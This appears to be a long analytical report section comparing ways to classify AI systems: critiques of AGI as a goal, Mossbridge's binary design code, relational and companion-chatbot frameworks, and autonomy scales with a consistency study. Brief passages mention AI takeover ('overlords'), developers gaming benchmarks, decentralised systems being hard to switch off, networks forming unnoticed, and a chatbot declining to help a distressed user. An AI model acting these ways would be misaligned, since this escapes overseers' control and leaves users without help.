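A yardstick can also influence what researchers try to build. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues describe six "traps" that they think the pursuit of AGI makes worse. El-Mhamdi is one of its 16 authors, so the paper is not independent support for his earlier arguments.

The "illusion of consensus" occurs when people believe they share a goal because they use the same word. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, imagines three people discussing AGI. One means OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain.

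Vague goals can also lead to or "supercharge" bad science, according to the paper. For example, researchers said a model showed "imagination" because it could connect particular objects with a wider visual scene, but they had not established that this was the same ability people have.

"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a social or political choice as purely technical. The paper gives universal intelligence as an example, because the mathematics of that measure makes it easy to overlook that somebody decided which environments should count most.

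In a "goal lottery", luck or money determines what researchers work on. For decades, researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's language models, for reasons that turned out to be wrong. It took off in the 2010s partly because suitable chips were available.

"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the extra work programmers create for themselves by postponing repairs. Developers who say a system can do anything can put off deciding what it is for. Testers then have no normal operating conditions to test it under.

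"Normalized exclusion" means leaving out people and academic fields that could have improved the work. Image-recognition software from large technology companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and still did so more than eight years after people first identified the problem.

The problems are real, but talk of AGI did not cause all of them. The image-recognition software was specialised, and the neglect of deep learning began long before the term AGI was common. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that talk of AGI makes such problems worse, and they support this mainly by argument and do not measure the effect. They are most convincing about generality debt, which comes directly from leaving a system's purpose open. Ranking systems by breadth can encourage this debt, because a developer can move up by adding tasks without working out which ones people need.

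They make three recommendations:

- **Specific goals.** Researchers should say exactly what they want to achieve, so that other people can judge whether it is worthwhile and whether they have achieved it.
- **Many goals and methods.** Instead of putting most computing power into AGI, the field should divide it more evenly among different approaches.
- **Wider participation.** Users, experts from other fields, people affected by AI and the workers who label its data should help choose the goals.

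If researchers still want one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, although they point out that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of patients or customers.

### Would a better definition help?

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that vagueness is a problem but want to solve it by defining AGI more precisely. They also separate AGI from other kinds of AI that people often confuse with it. "Recursive AI" can do all the work of developing better AI, "pandemic AI" can create dangerous new pathogens, and "replacement AI" makes human labour obsolete. Some of these could arrive before AGI. The distinctions largely meet the demand for specific terms and let people discuss a particular danger without first agreeing on whether a system is general.

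The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the paper because he wants to clarify what it means for a mind to be flexible and general. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he rejects definitions based on profit, since iPhones have earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being AGI. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he describes generality as "the ability to cope with new things". His reservations about the paper include its fairly arbitrary weights and its use of benchmarks, which developers can game. He hopes researchers will keep revising it.

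On the day the paper came out, Marcus also argued in the *New York Times* that AGI may not be the right goal for now, and that companies should concentrate on specialised tools. The two positions are compatible, because a person can want an accurate measure of how general AI systems are without wanting developers to maximise generality. Marcus's defence is therefore a stronger argument for using AGI as a yardstick than for pursuing it as a goal.

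Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps, but they give three reasons to abandon it as a goal anyway. A single goal conflicts with their call for many specific ones. The words "intelligence" and "generality" encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. A grand goal for technology can also make people lose sight of whom the technology should help.

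Later events support the point about hype. Four months after Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that AI needs only "sufficient breadth and depth" of ability to count as generally intelligent. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the term had kept a stable meaning for years until others weakened it. Salvaggio (2026) wrote in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that calling language models intelligent tells people little about them, and asked for clear descriptions of what they do.

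The original meaning of artificial general intelligence was less stable than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest. Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people in industry and war, while Legg and Hutter's was about success in all computable environments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also doubted that language models could manage long tasks, which the leading models now do routinely. But the dispute shows that people don't necessarily use a precise definition once it is published.

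### Phlogiston and word processors

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, wants scientists to abandon the idea of general intelligence. She compares it to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning materials released. They thought a candle went out in a closed jar because the air couldn't absorb any more phlogiston. But the theory had trouble explaining why metals get heavier when they burn, and chemists gave it up once they understood oxygen. Vallor thinks a richer account of separate abilities can likewise do everything that the idea of general intelligence did, and do it better.

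In the summary of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, she urges people to stop asking when AGI will arrive and to ask instead which abilities people and the planet need but do not yet have.

4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) accepts much of this as science but not as a description of products. Word processors transformed office work, even though there is no single ability to process words and they can't do everything a 1960s secretary did. AGI could similarly mean a machine that does enough intellectual tasks to make hiring people uneconomic, whether or not those tasks have anything deep in common.

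The analogy shows that a rough concept can help predict effects, but such a concept doesn't provide some of what people want from a scale of generality. A buyer who knows that a program is a word processor knows roughly what it does, but not how it will handle an unfamiliar task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that excellent results on one kind of task do not justify assuming broad abilities.

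Experiments can test whether a general score predicts more than that. Ho and colleagues' combined score usually predicted performance on long tasks better than a single test did, which is evidence against Vallor's comparison, at least for models that are already broad. But she claims that a full set of separate abilities would predict better still, and comparing the combined score with individual tests does not settle that.

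Toner takes a position between the two. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and thinks the term was useful while all AI systems were far from the cloud, because it distinguished the narrow programs of the early 2000s, such as spam filters, from the much broader ones researchers hoped to build. The best systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some definitions and failing others. She recommends naming the milestone that matters, such as AI that can do all AI research or that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. For ranking, this means breadth can still separate GPT-6 Astra from a spam filter, but is much less reliable for deciding which of two leading models is ahead.

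## The proposal to classify systems by their relationships with people and other AIs

Even a reliable score for breadth wouldn't show who controls an AI system or whether people become more capable by using it. *Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a "Binary Stream" System-Designation Approach* (Mossbridge, 2024) argues that designers usually ask what an AI will do before they ask how it will interact with the rest of the world, and so make important choices without noticing. For example, someone who has never worked with robots may build another disembodied model without considering whether it should have a body.

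Mossbridge wants designers to make these choices deliberately. She also uses them to classify AI systems, and breadth of ability isn't among them.

### Ten choices and a number

The scheme has ten factors with two options each. The first option adds nothing to a system's code, and the second adds the value in the left-hand column.

| Value | Factor | Adds nothing | Adds the value |
|---|---|---|---|
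| 1 | Relationship with humans | Collaborative: improves by working with people | Competitive: doesn't learn from people after release |
| 2 | Control | At least two independent owners with different incentives | One owner |
| 4 | Learning from other AIs | Learns from other models while in use | Doesn't |
| 8 | Human potential | Aims to develop its users | Leaves users as they are |
| 16 | Emotion | Expressive | Inert |
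| 32 | Culture | Adapts to the user's culture | Doesn't |
| 64 | Embodiment | Constantly senses its own state, such as its battery charge | Doesn't |
| 128 | "Nonlocal access" | Enabled | Disabled |
| 256 | Serendipity | Output varies, so it can feel unique to the moment | Output is consistent |
| 512 | Sentience | Has subjective experience beyond reasonable doubt | No such proof |

There are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Each value is double the one before, so every combination has a different total, and anyone who knows the total can work out all ten choices.

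Mossbridge's main example is software that shuffles songs for a listener. It is collaborative because it learns which songs the listener likes. It also adapts to tastes that culture has shaped, and its apparently random order allows serendipity. Its code therefore leaves out the values 1, 32 and 256, and is 512 + 128 + 64 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 734. She thinks Siri and Alexa probably belong to the same class, and that programs that generate images, songs or videos can too.

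Most chatbots differ from the song shuffler in being emotionally expressive and having some features that help their users develop. These differences subtract 16 and 8 from the shuffler's code, giving 710. Mossbridge instead gives chatbots 582 because she thinks they may have nonlocal access, which subtracts another 128.

Collaborative systems have even codes, competitive systems have odd codes, and sentient systems have codes below 512. Mossbridge arranged the factors this way because she considers sentience and the relationship with humans the two most important predictors of an AI's impact. A category can also leave some factors open. "Category-2/0-4/0", for example, covers all 256 combinations in which control is decentralised and the AIs learn from each other. One of the few existing examples she knows of is OpenCog Hyperon, a project of Ben Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET.

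### Problems with the code

The word "competitive" is misleading, because Mossbridge uses it for any system that doesn't learn from people after its release. AlphaFold would be competitive under this definition, although it helps biologists rather than competing with them. The definition would also classify as collaborative a program that learned an accountant's job by watching her so that her employer could dismiss her.

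The definition can also give one system two codes. Mossbridge counts every system that uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, as collaborative. If developers do this before releasing a chatbot and then leave the model unchanged, the chatbot is collaborative because of how it was trained and competitive because it has stopped learning, so its code could be 710 or 711.

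Some of the classes are too broad to be much use. An image generator and a song shuffler can both be 734, though only the image generator can produce a fake photograph of a politician. A chatbot with a code of 710 differs from the song shuffler on only two of the ten factors. If its developers taught it to prove new theorems or find security flaws, its code could remain 710. Anyone worried about misuse would still need a separate measure of ability.

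The numbers don't form a scale, so the gap between two codes doesn't measure how much the systems differ. For example, the systems coded 511 and 512 differ on all ten factors, while those coded 582 and 710 differ only on nonlocal access.

The nonlocal access factor rests on claims outside accepted science. A system has nonlocal access if it can obtain or transmit information that isn't present in the here and now as people perceive it, for example by working with "human intuitives" to predict rare events. Nobody can use the nonlocal correlations in quantum physics to send a message. Mossbridge expects evidence to show eventually that most AI systems have this access, but she marks it as disabled in her worked tables to avoid arguing about it while introducing the scheme. Her code for chatbots doesn't follow that convention. Dropping the factor would leave nine others and lose nothing that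 anyone can currently observe.

Mossbridge acknowledges that the choices are really matters of degree, that they may not be independent and that people may disagree about a system's code. Such disagreements could be common, because two experts who agreed on each of the ten factors 90% of the time, independently of the others, would agree on the whole code only 35% of the time (0.9^10). Mossbridge doesn't report testing how often experts agree, or evidence that systems with the same code have similar effects. She presents the scheme as a starting point and hopes that researchers will model and test the consequences of different choices.

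Several of Mossbridge's questions are still worth asking. Suppose two mathematics tutors use the same model and score the same on every test of ability, but one gives hints until the pupil finds the answer and the other supplies the answer at once. Her factor for human potential can distinguish them, which a measure of breadth can't do. It also matters whether one company controls a system, since that company can change it for everyone, and whether AIs learn from each other, since they may pass on mistakes.

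People can investigate these questions with ordinary evidence and report the answers separately rather than as a single number. The answers would fit well into profiles like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, alongside generality and autonomy. They can't entirely replace assessments of ability, because a tutor that is bad at mathematics won't develop its pupils, however patient it is.

### AI as a student of humanity

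Mossbridge (2024) wrote a later essay, *Shifting the Human-AI Relationship*, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. She recommends that people treat AI as a learning partner, much like a student learning about humanity, instead of as a "service animal" that carries out tasks.

She recommends treating AI respectfully and cooperatively, citing the Pygmalion effect, in which pupils do better when their teachers expect more of them. She also recommends making use of the differences between human and artificial minds. Her analogy is the partnership between plants and certain fungi, which supply the roots with water and phosphorus in exchange for carbohydrates. She believes a "third mind" can emerge from a similar partnership between a person and an AI.

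GPT-4o contributed six design changes. For example, an AI could end a conversation by summarising what it has learned, show its progress on a "learning dashboard" or ask for feedback when it finishes a task.

The argument relies on analogies, not experiments. A pupil may work harder after noticing a teacher's confidence, but that is no evidence that respect improves an AI's answers. The design changes could also mislead people. If a model's replies describe what it has learned but it keeps no record of the conversation, the user may believe in a partnership that doesn't exist.

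The learning-partner model requires an AI that can learn from conversations and form models of its own mind, its partner's mind and the "third mind". A song shuffler couldn't do this, even if people treated it with respect. The model is therefore a goal for fairly adaptable systems and can't be used to classify all AI systems.

### Beneficial general intelligence

The Beneficial AGI Summit, held in Panama City in early 2024, also considered both relationships and ability. *From AGI to BGI* (Wood and Angelica, 2024) reports that the name "beneficial general intelligence" (BGI) emerged during the event's planning. Goertzel's earlier AGI conferences had focused on which combinations of hardware, software and data would produce AGI. Participants at the summit asked which "architectures" would make AGI beneficial, and they counted human relationships as part of the architecture.

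Goertzel wanted to speed up progress towards BGI while defending against its dangers and decentralising control. Both ideas were popular, but many people were unsure what they implied. For instance, decentralisation makes it harder for one company to misuse a system, but it can also make the system harder to switch off. A panel on the foundations of morality reached no firm conclusions either. Wood, who advises SingularityNET, still considered the summit a potential turning point in the debate about AGI.

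BGI adds conditions to generality and doesn't replace it. AlphaFold can't be a beneficial *general* intelligence, however many patients it helps.

Mossbridge connects BGI with "System-0", her name for a system that takes the first option on every factor. It would be sentient, embodied, emotionally expressive and under decentralised control, among other things. But System-0 doesn't have to be general, so a sentient robot pet could qualify in principle. Mossbridge accepts that sentience doesn't guarantee a good influence, and she considers finding the best design for each purpose more important than finding out whether System-0 is beneficial.

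### Stages towards a shared intelligence

In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2024), Friston, Ramstead and colleagues object to the common picture of AGI as a single, superintelligent individual. They work with the AI company VERSES on active inference, a theory in which an intelligent system models its surroundings and acts both to get what it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. They propose five stages of AI development.

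| Stage | What the system does |
|---|---|
| S0: Systemic | Turns inputs into outputs that score well on a set measure |
| S1: Sentient | Plans actions that will bring information or preferred results |
| S2: Sophisticated | Also considers what it will believe after acting |
| S3: Sympathetic | Takes the perspective of its users and of other AIs |
| S4: Shared | Forms a collective intelligence with other AIs and possibly people |

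"Sentient" here means only that the system responds to sensory input, whereas in Mossbridge's scheme it means that the system is conscious. Friston and colleagues say that S2 corresponds to AGI in the popular account of AI's progress. AGI is therefore the third of five stages, and both stages above it involve relationships.

They illustrate shared intelligence with an elephant in a dark room. One person could identify it by feeling the tail, the legs and the trunk in turn. A group could do so faster if each person felt one part and told the others, as long as they all knew what a trunk was.

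Suppose the odds of an elephant are 1 to 99 at first. Finding a tail, a leg or a trunk is ten times as likely if there is an elephant, and the three clues are independent. Someone who finds one clue has odds of 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. All three clues raise the odds to 1,000 to 99, or about 91%. Three people with one clue each can therefore reach 91% by talking, but if they don't share a language, they all stay at 9%. Their individual abilities are the same in both cases, so testing each person alone would not reveal the difference.

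Relationships matter a great deal in this scale, but so does ability. Friston and colleagues define S3 as a use of sophisticated AI, so a system has to reach S2 first. Taking someone else's perspective is also an ability that researchers can test in a single system.

It isn't clear that the stages have to come in this order. Friston and colleagues mention schools of fish that can detect changes in light over a wide area, although each fish senses only the light around it. A group can evidently have abilities that its members lack, even if the members aren't very sophisticated. Friston and colleagues do say that an ant colony, whose members are mostly replaceable copies, is a poor model for the network they want. That is a reason to prefer one kind of collective, but it doesn't show that collectives must come last.

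The proposal gave timeframes of one year for S2, two years for S3 and eight years for S4. These timeframes apply to systems built on active inference, so the progress of language models since then does not directly test them.

A high stage isn't necessarily a desirable one. S4 closely resembles the "patchwork AGI" of Tomašev and colleagues, who worry that such a network could form without anyone noticing. Friston and colleagues consider their approach responsible and desirable, although they warn that it could reproduce existing biases and concentrations of power. To decide who is right about a particular network, people would need to know who can inspect and stop it, and they can't learn that from its stage.

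### Pets, aliens and lovers

The technology writer Kevin Kelly doesn't arrange relationships in stages. The Technium's *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves*, an essay on his blog, describes five models of how people may relate to AIs:

- **Pets** are good at one job and bad at others. One might translate well but be unable to navigate.
- **Aliens** are more advanced and think differently from people, which makes them useful collaborators.
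- **Spirits** are slow, diffuse intelligences that inhabit and protect something like a power grid.
- **Slaves** are obedient and capable, and people consider them disposable.
- **Overlords** surpass people and take over. Kelly thinks this is highly unlikely.

Most of these relationships require a certain level or kind of ability. A pet that became much more capable would count as an alien, and only an extremely capable system could be an overlord. Slavery is the main exception, because one owner could treat a system as a slave while another treated the same system as a collaborator. Kelly wants to discourage treating AIs as slaves because he believes people who mistreat AIs will also mistreat people.

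Kelly did not expect people to have AI friends, co-workers or lovers, at least not for long, but many people already did. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) report in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that the companion app Replika had more than 25 million users by 2023, and that about half of its users had made the AI their romantic partner. A classification based on predicted relationships can easily leave out some that people actually form.

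Such attachments don't require a very capable system. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes the reaction to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple rules. The secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him write the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

Kirk and colleagues think people can form a relationship with a machine only if it gives social cues, such as jokes or greetings, and seems to be the source of what it says. Heavy use isn't enough. People in Britain spend almost five hours a day on their phones, but they mostly use them to reach other people.

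Proponents expect relationships with AI systems to deepen as the systems become more personalised and do more for their users. A system that remembers its user provides continuity and becomes harder to replace. One that also takes over many tasks creates new kinds of dependence. A system therefore doesn't need broad abilities for a relationship to begin, but they can make the relationship much stronger.

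### Norms for different relationships

Some researchers want to base rules for AI on the role a system plays. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, imagine a lonely, depressed user who asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking elsewhere. This reply would be a serious fault in a mental health app but might be a sensible limit for a mathematics tutor, even if both used the same underlying model.

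Earp and colleagues describe relationships by four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. People expect friends to care for each other, for instance, and usually object if a friend keeps a strict account of favours, though keeping accounts is normal between a seller and a customer. In studies of Americans, these expectations predicted moral judgements about human relationships better than people's kinship, social closeness or dependence on each other did.

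That is good evidence for classifying human relationships in this way, but people may not apply the same norms to machines. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* treats this as an open question. Some users of AI companions who participated in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) wondered whether loyalty and exclusivity should apply to a partner that isn't human.

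The properties of AI also limit which norms make sense. An AI doesn't get tired and can help many people at once, so in some ways it may provide care more reliably than a person. But Earp and colleagues assume that current systems have no feelings or welfare, so users can't really care for the systems in return. They also doubt that an AI could have legitimate authority over a person. Their approach therefore depends on properties like these, but hardly at all on how many tasks a system can do.

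Most relationships with an AI also involve the company that provides it. Earp and colleagues compare the company to parents who hire a nanny. Parents normally care about the child for the child's own sake, whereas a company may care about its users only as long as they are profitable. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, Replika's developer removed the app's romantic and sexual features without warning, and many users grieved. The app could still do most of what it had done before, so its score on a measure of breadth would have changed very little. This example supports Mossbridge's decision to include control among her factors.

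### Tiers and laws

Pasandi and Pasandi rank systems by their relationships. They assign each system to one of four tiers according to its features, and the developer's duties increase with each tier.

| Tier | Typical features | Developer's main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Tool use | Separate, limited exchanges, as with a calculator | Ordinary product safety |
| 1: Instrumental | Adapts to the user's behaviour | Explain how it adapts |
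| 2: Affective | Remembers the user and responds to moods | Assess and answer for the emotional effects |
| 3: Deep bond | Has a constant personality and acts as a companion | Arrange clinical oversight and help users through changes |

The tiers require a few specific abilities, such as memory, but not a wide range of them. A companion that can only chat is in tier 3, while a much more capable system that answers single questions may be in tier 0. Developers can also check most of the features that determine a system's tier before release.

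However, the features don't always predict the relationship. ELIZA had almost none of them, yet some users became attached to it. Pasandi and Pasandi put LaMDA, the Google chatbot that an engineer declared sentient in 2022, in tier 2. Their description of that tier includes memory that persists between conversations, but they mention only LaMDA's memory within a conversation. They seem to have relied partly on the engineer's reaction, which nobody could have known in advance.

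Pasandi and Pasandi argue that existing rules treat every encounter with AI as the use of a tool. They scored seven sets of laws and guidelines, including the EU's AI Act, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.82 for dealing with bias but only 0.08 for dealing with relationships.

Some newer laws classify systems by their relationships with people. California enacted one on 13 October 2025, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) defines a "companion chatbot" as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes some systems, including bots used only for customer service.

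This definition combines ability, relationship and use. A chatbot has to be *capable* of meeting social needs, but a company can avoid the category by using the same model for customer service. New York's 2025 law is slightly narrower, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, because the law also refers to remembering the user's history and starting conversations unprompted.

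China's rules cover systems that simulate human personality in continuous emotional interactions (Macau Post Daily, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026). They took effect on 15 July (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). Legislators have therefore found relationships definite enough to use in law, at least for one kind of product. The rules don't provide a way to compare a protein predictor with a weather model, since neither has this kind of relationship with people.

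### One calculator, two relationships

*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) goes further and defines AI itself as a relationship in which a device appears to do some of a person's mental work, so even using an abacus can count as AI. The relationship may enhance a person's thinking, replace it harmlessly, or displace it, so that the person loses skills or never acquires them.

A calculator displaces thinking if a child uses it instead of learning to add. An adult who can already add loses nothing by using the same calculator and saves time. The calculator has the same abilities in both cases, so the difference must come from how people use it. This is the clearest example of a classification by relationships that replaces a classification by ability instead of relying on one.

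The disadvantage is that nobody can classify a calculator before someone uses it. The categories are also difficult to apply. Guest describes the adult's calculator as enhancement in one place and replacement in another, although the categories can overlap. And because Guest defines displacement as harmful, people have to establish that a use does harm before they can classify it as displacement, so they can't use the category to predict harm.

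Even users may be wrong about their relationship with an AI. Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, held workshops with 22 researchers who used chatbots to summarise interviews and suggest research questions. The organisers compared the chatbot conversations with what participants said about AI in surveys and discussions. Participants often described the relationship one way and behaved another, for example calling the chatbot a tool while talking to it much as they would to a person.

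The study was small, and its volunteers had responded to a poster about relationships between humans and AI, so it can't show how common such mismatches are. But it does give reason to doubt a single fixed label. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) likewise allows for several relationships within one decision. A regulator classifying a chatbot by its relationships would have to examine real conversations as well as ask users about them, and the most intimate relationships would be the hardest to examine without invading privacy.

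## Classifying systems by the role they leave to people

It is usually easier to find out who does which part of a job than what relationship a user has with a chatbot, because users often misdescribe that relationship. Either a person or software can do each part of the job: planning the work, carrying it out, approving it, and stopping it if it goes wrong. Engineers have sorted machines this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment to the standard levels of driving automation.

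### From tool to agent

Morris and colleagues' grid of performance and breadth comes with a separate scale of autonomy.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Grammar checker |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising a set of documents |
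| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI share goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does smaller tasks | Research on protein folding |
| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | Personal assistant (not yet possible in 2023) |

Morris and colleagues say that greater ability "unlocks" the higher levels but doesn't determine which level people use. They expect a narrow system to work well as a consultant once it reaches expert performance. A general system can probably do so at the "emerging" level, because it may already do some tasks much better than most others. Level 5 probably requires a general system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults. It also requires particular skills, such as knowing when to consult a person.

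People may still choose a lower level of autonomy than the system allows. Even if cars could drive themselves perfectly, a learner and the examiner testing them would need a car the learner could drive.

A system's ability therefore limits how much autonomy will work well, but people can give it more than that. For example, a company can let a poor chatbot issue refunds unsupervised. This will probably go badly, but the chatbot will still be at level 5 until someone steps in.

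The protein example shows how hard it is to separate a system's ability from the role it leaves to people. A biologist who gives AlphaFold a sequence and then studies the predicted shape is in charge throughout, which seems closer to using a tool than to following an expert. AlphaFold's ability may have influenced its place on a scale that is meant to reflect only the role left to people.

### Five roles for the user

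Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, look at the same division of work from the user's side. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they argue that developers can choose this separately from the agent's ability. To illustrate, they describe a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022, and they change only the user's role while keeping the model, its tools and the request the same.

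- **Operator (level 1).** The user finds the reports and analyses the data. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when asked and helps complete lines of code.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** They agree on a plan and divide the work. The agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent does the work but asks which topics to explore further. The user can comment or pause the agent, but may be unable to edit its work directly.
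- **Approver (level 4).** The agent contacts the user only if it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for something important. It chooses a format for the report and asks the user only to confirm it.
- **Observer (level 5).** The agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read a log of its actions and press an emergency off switch.

On Morris and colleagues' scale, a "consultant" is an AI that advises a person, but on Feng and colleagues' scale, it is a person who advises an AI. Anyone who describes a system as "level 3" or "consultant" therefore has to say which scale they mean.

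Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from "agency", which depends on what an agent can do. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes finding an agent's level through "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, testers repeat the tasks with increasing help from a user. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. If the required rate is 80%, an agent that succeeds on 85% of the tasks alone is at level 5. An agent that succeeds on 60% alone, 70% with the user's approvals and 82% once the user answers its questions is at level 3.

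This test partly measures ability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate. A careless agent that never asks for anything and fails 40% of the time can't qualify for level 5, although it leaves its user as little to do as a reliable one. A regulator would especially want to know about that agent. Checking what the user can see, change and stop is a safer way to assign a level to a system already in use.

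Organisations can already apply the five roles to their own agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses them to help rank internally built agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher risk levels.

### Generality as one dimension of four

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles combine autonomy with generality and two other properties. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its environment, and it counts for more in the physical world than in a simulation. A program that makes financial trades has more efficacy than one that recommends them to a person. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple goal to balancing many subgoals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give four systems these scores out of 5:

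| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude are equally general, but Claude scores a point higher on everything else. The Waymo car is less general than either, yet it has the most autonomy and efficacy of the four. Ranking by generality alone would put a car that drives itself through traffic below a chatbot that can affect the world only through people who read its answers.

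Only part of the profile describes an agent's relationship with people. Autonomy does, and efficacy partly does, because it depends on whether a person stands between the agent and the outside world. Goal complexity and generality are abilities. The profile is therefore a compromise between the two yardsticks, and adding up its scores would defeat its purpose. Waymo would total 14 and Claude 13, but the difference would be meaningless because there is no reason to think that a point of autonomy is worth a point of generality.

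An agent's profile can also change while the underlying model stays the same. Adding tools can raise a model's efficacy, and adding memory lets it pursue longer and more complex goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when such changes turn one agent into a different one, a question anyone keeping a register of agents would have to answer.

### One model, three jobs

Suppose a company uses the same general model in three ways. As a drafting aid, it rewords sentences when an employee asks. As a coding agent, it plans, writes and tests changes to the company's software, but an engineer has to approve them before they take effect. As a purchasing agent, it orders and pays for office supplies overnight, and a manager can only read the log and switch the agent off. The table gives a reasonable placement for each use.

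| Scale | Drafting aid | Coding agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality of the model | Same | Same | Same |
| Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | 1: Tool | 4: Expert | 5: Agent |
| Feng and colleagues: the user's role | 1: Operator | 4: Approver | 5: Observer |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | 1: Restricted | 3: Intermediate | 4: High |

If the model writes "120 chairs" instead of "12 chairs" in a letter, the employee can correct it before sending. If it makes the same mistake in the code for an order form, the engineer may notice. If it makes the mistake as a purchasing agent, it buys 120 chairs without anyone checking the order. The model is equally general in all three cases, so the company can't see this difference from a generality rank. It can see the difference from the role each system leaves to people, but not how often the model makes such mistakes.

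The purchasing agent is also hard to place on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale, which divides environments into simulated, mediated by people, and physical. An online payment is real, no person has to carry it out, and the agent handles no physical objects. The scale would benefit from a category for direct action through computers, which is how most of today's agents work.

### Do people agree on the classes?

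A classification is of little use to a regulator if different people put the same system in different classes. In *Classifying AI Systems*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Aiken (2021) tested whether people classify systems consistently. In the study, 361 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, made 1,831 classifications. Each participant read short descriptions of several systems, such as a missile defence system, a credit scorer and a program that plays Go, and classified them with one of four frameworks.

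Three of the frameworks classified systems only by autonomy and impact, and differed mainly in how they named the levels of autonomy. One used "high", "medium", "low" and "none", another used "significant", "some" and "minimal", and the third used "action", "decision" and "perception". Under the third, a system with action autonomy acts by itself, one with decision autonomy recommends an action for a person to carry out, and one with perception autonomy only flags information. The fourth framework covered nine properties, including a system's task and the kind of data it used.

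Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of participants chose the same level. The "action, decision, perception" framework did best of the three short ones. Even so, participants using it rated autonomy consistently for only two of eight systems, and impact for five. Individual participants matched the experts' rating 48% of the time for autonomy and 73% for impact. Random guessing among three levels would match 33% of the time.

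The counts are imprecise because an average of about 40 people rated each system with each framework in the round that tested this one. A measured agreement of 65% therefore has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and a few of the systems could easily have fallen on the other side of the threshold. However, autonomy was harder to rate than impact under all four frameworks, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

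Most participants knew little about AI, but expertise may not solve the problem. The eleven US government officials who took part also agreed more often about impact than about autonomy, though they are far too few to draw a firm conclusion from. The experts who provided the reference ratings also disagreed about some systems.

Published ratings also conflict. Aiken classifies AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, as highly autonomous because it chooses its own moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo only an intermediate rating, partly because people have to start and end its games. Both ratings are reasonable, but they are based on different ideas of what counts as human involvement.

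These results count against relational classification, but they don't show that generality is easier to judge, because participants didn't rate generality under any of the frameworks. The nearest comparison comes from the nine-property framework, under which participants identified the kinds of task each system did, such as recognition or forecasting. Most participants identified at least one task correctly for six of the seven systems, but none of the seven received a consistent autonomy rating that matched the experts'. People may therefore find it easier to judge what a system does than how independently it does it.

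Participants did better when they had a one-page summary of the levels, and descriptive names worked better than "high" and "low". Feng and colleagues also give their roles descriptive names, so "approver" may work better than "high autonomy", but they don't report testing whether people assign the roles consistently.

### How much autonomy users grant

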